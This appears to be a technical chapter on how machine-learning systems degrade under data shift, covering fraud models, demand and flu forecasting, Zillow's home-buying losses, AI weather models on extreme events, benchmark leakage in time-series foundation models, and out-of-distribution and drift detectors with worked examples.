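A random split can overstate a model's performance by different amounts, depending on which later period it is compared with. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) measured this for models that predict clicks on advertisements, using ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click. ROC-AUC was about 0.014 higher on the random split than on one later test day, but less than 0.001 higher than on another. Testing on only one later period can therefore give the false impression that time does not matter.

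Fraud detection models can perform much worse when tested on data from after their training period. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) tested a model of illicit activity in a network of transactions that were not card payments. Average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds, fell from 0.925 on validation data to 0.537 in a later test period. Part of this fall is probably because illicit transactions had become rarer, which lowers precision even if the model ranks transactions just as well.

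In their 2015 study, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues created abrupt changes by joining a month of payments from 2013 to a month from 2014. The table shows the average share of daily alerts that were real frauds in the month before the join and the month after.

| Months joined | Late labels only | Late labels and feedback, separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013, August 2014 | 29.1% → 53.6% | 59.8% → 71.4% |
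| October 2013, September 2014 | 75.7% → 37.4% | 78.8% → 59.4% |
| November 2013, August 2014 | 62.2% → 51.5% | 76.8% → 67.5% |

Precision halved in one case and rose in another, even though each join skips most of a year. The amount of fraud may partly explain the difference. If investigators check 100 cards a day and thieves are using only 40, precision cannot exceed 40% however good the model is. In the later study, every classifier's precision peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards. When the experiment was repeated in that study with ten joined streams, precision, counted by card, fell by 12.5% with late labels only and by 7.7% with separate classifiers.

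Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained models on the first 60% of IEEE-CIS, a public set of payments, and tested them on four later periods of 59,054 payments each. One model was an isolation forest, which uses no labels and flags payments that differ from the majority. Its F1 score fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the last, and the area under its precision–recall curve (similar to average precision) fell by 46%. Fraud became only 13% rarer between those two periods, so the lower fraud rate cannot account for most of the fall.

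Frauds had apparently become harder for isolation forests to distinguish from ordinary payments, however recently the model was trained. Ozechi trained another forest on each later period. These did somewhat better than the original, but all of them did worse on the last test period than on the first, even the one trained on the last period's payments.

A random forest that learned from fraud labels showed no significant drop in ROC-AUC, but ROC-AUC can miss changes that matter to a bank. In the million-payment example, the rise in false alarms from 0.1% to 0.5% cuts precision from 62% to 24% but may lower ROC-AUC by only about 0.004 or less.

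None of these studies supports a standard monthly rate of performance loss. The isolation forest's largest loss came between the second and third periods, and the precision of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' classifiers both rose and fell. A bank that multiplied the loss from one quiet month by twelve could badly underestimate or overestimate the yearly loss.

### Large transaction models

Payment companies have begun to replace hand-made running features with large networks that read the payment history directly. *TransactionGPT* (2025) presents one that first encodes each payment's details and then the sequence of payments. The financial company Revolut trained another, PRAGMA, on 24 billion events from 26 million customers, according to *CADENCE* (2026).

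Most of the evidence for these models comes from the companies that build them. Yeh and Saini (2025), in *TREASURE*, report that Visa's model improved detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over production systems. This relative figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since it could mean a rise from 5% to 10.6% or from 40% to 84%.

Han and colleagues describe Ant's model, which has about 7 billion parameters, in more detail. Before training on any fraud labels, its sequence component learns to match the beginning of each payment history with a summary of what the customer did next. This could help when labels are late, because the model can learn new spending habits without waiting for disputes. However, the researchers tested it with few labels rather than late ones.

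The benefit of pretraining varied by dataset. For the Hong Kong payment service AlipayHK, the pretrained model used a tenth of the labels and caught 28% of frauds among the riskiest 0.5% of payments. The same network without pretraining caught 10% using all the labels. For a global e-marketplace, a pretrained model with a quarter of the labels beat the network trained on all the labels without pretraining by 8.3% to 7.8%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

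Han and colleagues also ran a live test from June to October 2026, in which Ant randomly assigned payments to the new model or one of two older ones. For the first eight weeks, the models scored payments without acting on the scores, so payments they would have stopped could go ahead and be labelled. This avoids much of the selective labelling problem. From August, each model could intervene in 0.5% of payments, and the company compared chargebacks, the money it had to return after disputes.

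| Model | Recall in the riskiest 0.5%, no intervention | Chargeback rate once the models intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, which Ant refits periodically | 7.4% | Baseline |
| Older neural network | 16.5% | 12.7% lower |
| New model | 29.8% | 28.3% lower |

The new model's recall is four times that of the boosted trees, but it reduces losses by only about a quarter. The boosted trees miss 92.6 of every 100 frauds and the new model misses 70.2, so if losses are proportional to missed frauds, they should fall by 24%. The measured reduction was 28%, or 26% after the researchers adjusted for differences in payment dates. The paper's headline figure, a 38% lower loss rate, covers all the payment businesses in the test.

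At this limit, the model still missed 70% of frauds, compared with 17% on a synthetic dataset from IBM. Results on synthetic payments can therefore be a poor guide to live performance.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison on old data, although the company ran the test itself and has published few details of the model. The financial records end on 25 October, only 11 days after the last payments in the test, so many disputes from the final weeks were probably missing. The missing disputes should affect the three models about equally, unless one of them misses frauds that customers take longer to notice. The paper does not break the results down by month, so they cannot show whether the new model's lead shrank as fraudsters got used to it.

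## Forecasting when past patterns stop holding

A shop knows by closing time how wrong that day's demand forecast was, while a bank may wait weeks to learn that it missed a fraud. Even so, the forecaster can make large errors for weeks after a sudden change, because most of the data in its window comes from before the change.

### Lag, noise and feedback

Suppose a shop sells 100 units a day until demand jumps to 200 and stays there. The forecaster predicts each day's sales as the average of the previous 28 days. A week after the jump, those 28 days include 21 at 100 and seven at 200, so the forecast is (21 × 100 + 7 × 200) / 28 = 125. A seven-day average would already be 200.

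| Days since the jump | 28-day average | 7-day average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 114 |
| 3 | 111 | 143 |
| 7 | 125 | 200 |
| 14 | 150 | 200 |
| 28 | 200 | 200 |

The shorter window follows noise more closely. If daily sales vary at random with a standard deviation of 20, the 28-day average has a standard deviation of about 4 and the seven-day average has one of about 8. A one-day promotion that doubles sales raises the seven-day forecast from 100 to 114 for the following week. Neither window catches up with steady growth. If demand rises by 2 units a day, the 28-day forecast stays 29 units too low and the seven-day forecast 8 units too low. Adaptive prediction intervals, which widen a forecast's stated range after recent misses, would warn the shop but leave the forecast unchanged.

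To predict several days ahead, many forecasters put their own prediction for tomorrow into the window as if it were an observation, then predict the day after. Suppose a model has learned from years of data that demand returns towards 100, closing a tenth of the gap each day:

next day = 100 + 0.9 × (today − 100)

After the jump to 200, the model predicts 190 for tomorrow, which is only 5% too low. To forecast further ahead, it uses each prediction as the next input, so 190 leads to 181, and the forecast falls to 148 for a week ahead and 105 for four weeks ahead. A test of one-day forecasts would not reveal this decline. Developers can avoid feeding predictions back in by training a separate model for each number of days ahead, but a week-ahead model trained on the same history would also learn to predict about 148.

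### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used counts of web searches to estimate what share of US doctor visits were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes this figure from surveillance reports, typically with a two-week delay. According to *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), Google's engineers searched 50 million terms for the best match to only 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms matched only because they were also seasonal, such as searches about high-school basketball, which the engineers had to remove. The first version still partly detected winter instead of flu, and it completely missed the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season.

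The engineers updated the system in 2009. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013. They were more than 50% too high for the 2011–12 season, and in February 2013 *Nature* reported that the system's estimate was more than double the CDC's.

Lazer and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a simple model that used only older CDC figures and the time of year. The simple model had a mean absolute error of 0.311, against 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two and adding Google's recent errors as an input reduced the error to 0.232. The searches therefore still contained useful information, but the fixed parameters no longer converted them into accurate estimates. Because one week's error helped to predict the next, a simple correction could have removed much of the error. For example, if last week's estimate was 50% too high, dividing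 this week's by 1.5 would help.

News coverage of flu may have prompted healthy people to search, but the researchers doubt that it could explain two years of high estimates. They suspect changes to Google's search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough. Either change could have increased flu searches even if flu cases had not risen. The researchers could not confirm this because Google never published the 45 search terms it used to make the estimates. If they are right, the cause resembles that of Waymo's school-bus recall, where an upgrade to one part of a system changed the inputs to another.

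### Zillow's exit from home buying

The property company Zillow ran a business called Zillow Offers, which bought, renovated and resold homes. Each purchase depended on a forecast of the home's resale price. On 2 November 2021, the company announced that it was closing the business. Zillow Group (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy, presumably under contracts it had already signed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that the whole operation lost more than $380 million in the third quarter, so the write-down was most of that loss.

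Zillow bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The write-down was about $31,000 per home bought. The Inquirer cites a Bloomberg report that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to investors for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the average overpayment was very roughly 8%.

An error of this size was ruinous partly because Zillow had chosen to buy so many homes. If it had bought a third as many with the same forecasts, the write-down would have been about a third as large. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that revenue from Zillow Offers had grown 531% in a year. The company had already stopped signing purchase contracts in October, blaming a renovation backlog and limited capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*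 (2021). Renovation delays also mean forecasting prices further ahead. In announcing the closure, chief executive Rich Barton said that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated", and that expanding further would make earnings too volatile.

A write-down cannot show whether the forecast was too high or the company knowingly bid above it to win more homes. Even an unbiased forecast can lead to overpayment, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose half of a company's offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, and owners accept 60% of the high ones and 20% of the low ones. Three-quarters of the homes it buys are then overpriced, and it overpays by 2.5% on average.

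### Electricity demand in the 2020 lockdowns

A clearer case of pure forecasting failure occurred in electricity grids when the lockdowns of spring 2020 suddenly cut demand. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes how French load forecasting models, which used the calendar and the weather, performed poorly from the start of the lockdown. This was concept drift, since demand on a cold Tuesday in March was no longer the same as before.

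Demand then recovered, which caused a second problem for models that forecast further ahead. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) tested a model for France and Germany that combines weather and calendar effects with a smoothed running level. Its errors in spring 2020 accumulated over the forecast period, apparently because the running level included the drop and carried it forward while actual demand recovered. If a change is temporary, a model that adapts to it quickly can do worse than one that adapts slowly.

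When the researchers later gave the model the dates of the lockdowns, it kept its underlying level near the earlier range and attributed a drop of 5.6 GW in France and 3.3 GW in Germany to the lockdowns. Forecasters at the time could not have known when the lockdowns would end, and the paper reports that such breaks were hard to capture accurately even with the dates.

Evidence on updating the models is mixed. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) found almost no benefit from fine-tuning several forecasters on new observations. A random forest's error, for example, was 8.20% with or without the update. A few weeks of lockdown data may carry too little weight against years of ordinary data. The paper instead fits a simple linear correction to the forecaster's recent errors, using data on how much people moved around.

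Obst and colleagues had more success with updating. They used a Kalman filter, which adjusts the model's coefficients with each new observation, and report significantly smaller errors than with traditional models. They also used data from Italy's lockdown to anticipate how behaviour would change in France. Strictly speaking, a model whose coefficients change this way learns while in use, so it is no longer a limited-memory system.

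### Training a weather model without strong storms

Researchers can remove hurricanes from a weather model's training data and retrain it, a kind of controlled test that is impossible for the 2020 pandemic. Machine-learned weather models take the state of the global atmosphere on a grid, predict the state six or twelve hours later, and use that prediction as the next input. A five-day forecast in six-hour steps therefore consists of 20 predictions, 19 of which start from the model's own output. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

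Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether such a model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. They then trained the model FourCastNet on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015:

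| Version | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong storms | All times with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which roughly means a storm of Category 3 to 5 (25% of the data) |
| Random | The same amount of data, but no times with strong storms |
| No Western Pacific | Times with strong storms in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No North Atlantic | Times with strong storms in the tropical North Atlantic |

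They trained five models on each version, starting each model from different random parameters. They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, the threshold they used for Category 5.

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the full and random versions reached Category 5. Every forecast from the version without strong storms stayed above 980 hPa (about Category 3) for all five days. When started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken, much as the demand forecaster predicted a return to 100. Across all 20 storms, a few of its forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the model had become unstable.

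The random version had lost just as much data and did about as well as the full one, so the amount of data cannot explain the failure. All three versions scored about the same on ordinary weather, on weaker storms and on the paths of strong storms, so a developer who tested only those would not have noticed the problem.

The training data for the version without strong tropical storms still included pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach them. Those storms did not help, because they draw their energy from a different process and have a different relation between wind and pressure. Strong tropical storms from another ocean did help, because they work in the same way as the test storms. The versions trained without strong storms from only one ocean predicted that all the test storms there would intensify, many to well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western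 Pacific storms, the version without strong storms from that ocean did about as well as the full one.

The error grew gradually as storms went beyond the training range. If the model doesn't forecast pressures below about 980 hPa, it is off by 5 hPa for a storm that reaches 975 hPa and by 20 hPa for one that reaches 960 hPa. But the failure is abrupt for people deciding whether to evacuate, because the model forecasts a moderate hurricane when a devastating one is coming, with no indication that the forecast is wrong. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share this limit because they learn in the same way, but the experiment tested only FourCastNet, which takes much less compute to train than newer models.

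### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested the newer AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi without retraining them. They compared these models with HRES, a single high-resolution run of the physics-based model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The test cases were times in 2020 when temperature or wind at a point on land broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can produce many heat records because each grid point counts separately.

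Over all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all forecast lengths, with the largest gap in forecasts for the next few days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors again began to grow near the edge of the training data, rising almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if the forecasts were softly capped near that record.

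Later papers dispute how much of this gap is due to the AI models themselves. The models in the test were trained to minimise squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to reach 30°C or 40°C, and the record is 38°C. The model always forecasts 35°C, which is below the record, even if it has learned the odds correctly. A single run of a physics-based model gives either 30°C or 40°C, so over many such days these runs forecast about the right number of records.

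Averaging does not fully explain the larger errors, though. On the days that reach 40°C, the average is always off by 5°C. A single run with the same information is off by either 0°C or 10°C, which gives a larger root mean square error of about 7°C. To do better on records, HRES must either have better information about them or forecast extremes more readily.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two AI ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if it didn't.

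| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | Baseline | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% |

The AI ensembles missed far fewer records than the raw physics-based one. A standard statistical correction removed most of the physics-based ensemble's misses, but the corrected ensemble forecast records too often.

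These results depend on which dataset is treated as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis, which contains 795,818 record temperatures. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. With ERA5 as the truth, the physics-based ensemble beat both AI ensembles on the three-day Brier score for records. With measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles again scored better, by 7% and 10%. The study covers only temperature in a single year, and Wessel and colleagues do not rule out that AI models extrapolate poorly.

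*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), to which the original comparison's lead author contributed, finds that the ranking of single forecasts depends on the scoring method. HRES tends to do best when the score covers only extremes that occurred. This method counts misses, which dominate the AI models' errors, but ignores false alarms, which dominate HRES's. The AI models generally do better on scores that count both. One of these scores favors the AI models by penalizing false alarms more heavily than misses. If the record is 38°C, forecasting 39°C when the temperature reaches 37°C incurs three times the penalty of forecasting 37°C when it reaches 39°C.

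*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrates every model's forecasts against the outcomes before comparing them. GraphCast and FuXi then give the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including record-breaking events. This comparison measures how much a user could learn from the forecasts after correcting them, so a model can do well even if its raw forecasts are too mild. The AI models evidently detect that extreme weather is coming more reliably than they predict how extreme it will be.

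### Familiar storms in unfamiliar places

Forecasts of tropical cyclones show the same difference in skill between predicting where a storm goes and how strong it gets. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on storms from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast location better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, but it underestimated peak winds. ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference winds on average. Sun and colleagues point out that a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare, so even a model trained on few strong storms can learn to predict the path.

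AI weather models can lose their advantage over physics-based models when a cyclone takes an unusual path. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

Weather that is unprecedented in one place may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the highest amount in the training data for its region. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) cites Sun et al. (2026), who found that GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model, forecast the rain up to eight days ahead. Sun et al. call this "translocation" because the models seem to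 have used what they learned from similar storms elsewhere. Dubai is one event, but the result agrees with the experiment in which training on storms from one ocean helped with forecasting storms in another. It also complicates Zhang and colleagues' test, which defines records place by place and so includes some weather that was in the models' training data for other regions.

An AI model's skill at forecasting large-scale weather patterns can also help a physics-based model. The same review describes a study of the July 2023 floods in North China, in which a regional physics-based model received the weather at its borders from Pangu-Weather instead of a global physics-based model. This extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from three days ahead to 8.5.

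### Time-series foundation models

Developers of time-series foundation models hope for the same kind of transfer between sales, traffic, electricity load and other series. These large networks train on many series and then forecast a new one from its recent values, without further training.

Broad training might help forecasting networks at a structural break, a sudden and lasting change in how a series behaves. A network trained on many series that jumped and stayed high could follow a jump faster than a 28-day average does. However, if the network sees only sales figures, it can't distinguish a lasting jump from a one-day promotion on the first day, no matter how many other series it has trained on.

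The accuracy of foundation models at forecasting is hard to measure because their training data may include the test data. A common baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, which might predict that next Monday's sales will equal last Monday's. It uses only the series' own past, so leaked data cannot improve it. Suppose the baseline's error is 10 and a foundation model's error on truly new data is 9. If leakage lowers the model's error to 6, the model appears 40% better than the baseline instead of 10%.

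*fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, distinguishes two kinds of leakage. A model may have trained on the test period itself, which directly inflates its score, or on earlier parts of the same series, so the series is not new to it. Detecting either kind from the outside is an unsolved problem, so the benchmark requires a leakage figure for each pretrained model. *TS-ICL* (2026) lists these figures as 28% of tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10% for TimesFM-2.5, 1% for TiRex and 0% for Toto-1.0, and excludes the first two models from its main comparison.

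Leakage can change scores considerably. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark whose creators unintentionally included three datasets on which some of the models had trained. It reports that these models had squared errors 47% to 184% lower than the best of the other models. An error can't be more than 100% lower, so the paper presumably means that the best of the other models had errors 47% to 184% higher, which would make the trained models' errors about 32% to 65% lower.

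A model can also benefit from training on a different series that covers the test period. *TS-Arena* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on a city's bus journeys and tested on its metro journeys. This kind of leakage matters most at a structural break. If the bus data include the spring of 2020, the model could appear to predict the collapse in metro journeys, which no forecaster could have predicted from earlier data.

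*TS-Arena* prevents this by having forecasters register their predictions before the outcomes exist. But researchers must then wait months for results, as *fev-bench* notes. They also cannot choose when past patterns break, so a live test in a quiet year would show little about how the models would handle a disruption like the one in 2020.

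## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and drift

Tests before release cannot cover every future disruption, so developers also monitor systems in use. A monitor can check whether a single input is unusual, whether the stream of data has changed, or whether the system is now wrong. The answers can differ:

| Situation | Unusual input? | Changed stream? | System wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tracker meets a carnival float and follows it correctly | Yes | No | No |
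| A bank gains many student customers, and its fraud scorer judges their payments as well as anyone's | No | Yes | No |
| A driver signals left but goes straight on, as a few always have, and the predictor expected a turn | No | No | Yes |

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compared several monitors on artificial data streams. A monitor that used only the inputs detected a covariate shift after about 1,000 observations but missed every change in the relation between inputs and answers. Monitors that used a model's errors also raised alarms under covariate shift, which could lead an engineer to retrain the model. Retraining in that case used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. The tests were small, with ten runs for each kind of stream.

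### Confidence, ensembles and distance

The simplest alarm score for a classifier is its confidence, the probability it gives to its top answer. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) found that confidence tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones or for OOD inputs. Low confidence is therefore some evidence of trouble, but high confidence doesn't reliably rule it out, because the usual formula for computing probabilities turns small differences between scores into large differences between probabilities. As a result, a classifier rarely divides its probability evenly even when no class fits, as with the mattress on the road.

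A calibrated classifier is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Developers can calibrate a classifier on held-out data, but a shift in the inputs can undo this. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of objects in dry weather, with an average confidence of 90%. If rain lowers its accuracy to 70% but its average confidence only to 85%, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

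A system can lose calibration and still rank cases correctly, as the fraud scorer did in the label-shift example. An engineer who knew the new fraud rate could correct its probabilities by multiplying the odds by five. The rain example has no such simple correction, because the detector has also become worse at telling objects apart.

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, often from different random starting points. How much they disagree about an input can serve as an alarm score. This score is useful when the training data are consistent with more than one answer, as with D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers on pixelated photographs, but it fails when the models make the same mistake. Five decision trees fitted to the x² example, for instance, would make nearly the same wrong predictions beyond the range of the training data.

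*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that more training data can make an ensemble worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. With enough familiar data, the models agree closely even though unfamiliar inputs still exist, so disagreement between them becomes a less reliable sign of such inputs. The researchers showed this with a statistical approximation to an ensemble, whose detection worsened as its training set grew.

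A third kind of score uses a network's features, the internal numbers it computes from an input before producing an answer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these features lie from the centre of the nearest class, relative to the usual spread of the data in that direction. A gap of 3 units counts as a distance of 1 if the standard deviation in that direction is 3, and as 6 if it is 0.5.

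Distance scores fail to detect unfamiliar inputs if the network has not learned features that distinguish them from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily because training had not required the network to tell them apart. The distance score detected the dogs with a ROC-AUC of 0.537, where guessing would give 0.5.

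A network can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input. A network trained only on pictures of cats and dogs learns the features that distinguish them, and a picture of an aeroplane may have some of those features. The network then confidently labels it a cat or a dog, although the picture as a whole resembles nothing in its training data.

### Forecasting the past

A trajectory predictor can test itself on movements it has already observed. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, turn this into an alarm score:

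1. They take a trained predictor and freeze its encoder, the part that converts a road user's history and surroundings into features.
2. They train a new decoder to forecast the second half of the observed history from the first half.
3. In use, the system compares this forecast with what the road user did and computes a loss, which is high if the forecast gave the true path a low probability.
4. The alarm score is the size of the loss's gradient at the input to the decoder's last layer. It measures how steeply the loss would change if the numbers there changed.

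The original predictor's forecasts stay the same, and the score takes 3 to 4 milliseconds to compute.

On one dataset, the loss alone was barely better than chance as a score, with a ROC-AUC of 51%, compared with 71% for the gradient. A simplified case shows how the two can differ. If a forecast is a bell curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ, the loss for a true position y is (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ln σ, plus a constant. Its slope with respect to μ has size |y − μ|/σ². A miss of 1 m with σ = 1 m and a miss of 0.77 m with σ = 0.5 m give almost the same loss, but the slope is 1 in the first case and about 3 in the second. So the gradient is larger when a narrow, confident forecast misses, which may partly explain why it works better.

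The table gives the ROC-AUC in each test, with the best of the other methods that the researchers tried.

| Dataset | What counted as unfamiliar | Forecasting the past | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | New cities, rain, sleet and snow | 71.0% | 56.8% |
| Argoverse | Right turns | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Argoverse | Left turns | 70.3% | 55.2% |
| Argoverse | Fast vehicles | 79.2% | 70.8% |
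| Highway simulator, merging | Collision one second later | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Highway simulator, intersection | Collision one second later | 96.1% | 67.9% |
| Highway simulator, roundabout | Collision one second later | 95.8% | 91.1% |

For the Argoverse tests, De Vita and colleagues removed the manoeuvre in question from the training data. These results are the least reliable, because they varied between runs and unfamiliar scenes often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, so an alarm triggered by high scores would go off in the wrong scenes. The researchers suspect that removing so much data harmed training.

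The Shifts and Argoverse tests also count it as a success when the score recognises a new city or a left turn, whether or not the predictor's forecast was wrong. The simulator test is closer to what an operator needs, because a collision is a real failure. But half of the 2,000 test runs for each task ended in a collision, a far higher share than on real roads.

### The cost of false alarms

A car that processes 10 frames a second processes 36,000 an hour, so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. If one frame in 10,000 is dangerous and the monitor catches 95% of those, it raises between three and four correct alarms an hour, less than 1% of all its alarms. Cutting false alarms to one an hour would require a false-alarm rate below 0.003%.

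ROC-AUC can hide this problem because it averages over all thresholds. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate catches only about 6% of unfamiliar scenes when its ROC-AUC is 71%, and about 57% when its ROC-AUC is 96%.

Researchers often report results at a threshold that lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. At that threshold, a system checking 10 familiar frames a second would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. When Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 image models at this threshold, scores based on confidence still missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

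A system could ignore isolated alarms and respond only to five in a row. This would remove nearly all false alarms if they were independent, but successive frames look almost the same, so one odd-looking lorry might set off the alarm in 30 consecutive frames. If every run were that long, 360 false alarms an hour would still cause 12 interruptions. Waiting for the fifth alarm also delays the response by 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 40 mph travels 7 m. Uber made a similar trade-off when it delayed emergency braking by one second.

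The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. Easing off the accelerator for two seconds does little harm, while stopping in a freeway lane can cause a crash.

### Unusual inputs and likely errors

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the usual scores, confidence and distance, do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Confidence reflects how much better one familiar class fits than the others. Many photographs in the standard ImageNet collection show objects from several classes, so a model is unsure about these familiar images. Distance depends on the features the network has learned, and the features that best detect one kind of unfamiliar image can be wrong for another.

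Operators have a more practical objection. They want to know when the system is likely to be wrong, and an unusual input may cause no error. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection generally did worse at detecting failures. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), one training method made an image classifier better at recognising handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but made its confidence a poorer guide to its mistakes on familiar pictures.

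One method uses separate scores for unfamiliarity and likely error, and accepts an output only if it passes both thresholds. On OpenOOD, a collection of standard tests, this helped considerably when the unfamiliar inputs were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. Part of the advantage comes from how it was measured. One measure uses the best pair of thresholds for the test data, and since either threshold can be set so low that it rejects nothing, two scores can never do worse than one on this measure. A working system has to fix its thresholds in advance and might gain less.

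Developers can also train a monitor on the system's own failures, as with MOON's deviation judge. This addresses the operator's question directly, but the monitor learns only from failures that someone has already observed or provoked.

Treating an unusual input with caution is reasonable even when the system's answer may be right, because accuracy on held-out data provides no evidence about such inputs. This argument is strong if the monitor raises one alarm a day, but not if it raises 360 an hour.

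Li, Lu and colleagues recommend deciding first whether the system should handle a change or flag it. A car, for example, needs to recognise pedestrians in snow, and an alarm on every snowy frame would not help. The two aims can conflict. In outlier exposure, developers train a network to be unsure about a chosen set of unfamiliar images. This improved detection in most of the researchers' tests with new classes, but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%.

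Benchmark results are a poor guide to choosing a detector. According to *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), rankings of detectors do not carry over from one benchmark to another. The paper also found that a standard set of supposedly "far" out-of-distribution images included a re-encoded copy of a familiar one. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that very different kinds of unfamiliar image receive overlapping scores, so an engineer can infer little about what has changed from the size of a score.

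### A drift detector step by step

Drift detectors look for a lasting change in a stream, and many monitor a model's errors. ADWIN, for example, compares the average error in two parts of a window and raises an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would explain. The Page–Hinkley test adds up increases in error above the normal level and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold λ. A tolerance δ keeps very small increases from adding up.

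Suppose a lane-change predictor is normally wrong 5% of the time, and the engineers choose δ = 0.05 and λ = 5. Let e_t be 1 if prediction t is wrong and 0 if it is right. A simplified version of the test calculates:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − 0.05 − δ)

Each wrong prediction adds 0.90 to S, and each right one subtracts 0.10, though S never falls below zero. Eight predictions might go as follows:

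| Prediction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| S | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 2.40 | 2.30 |

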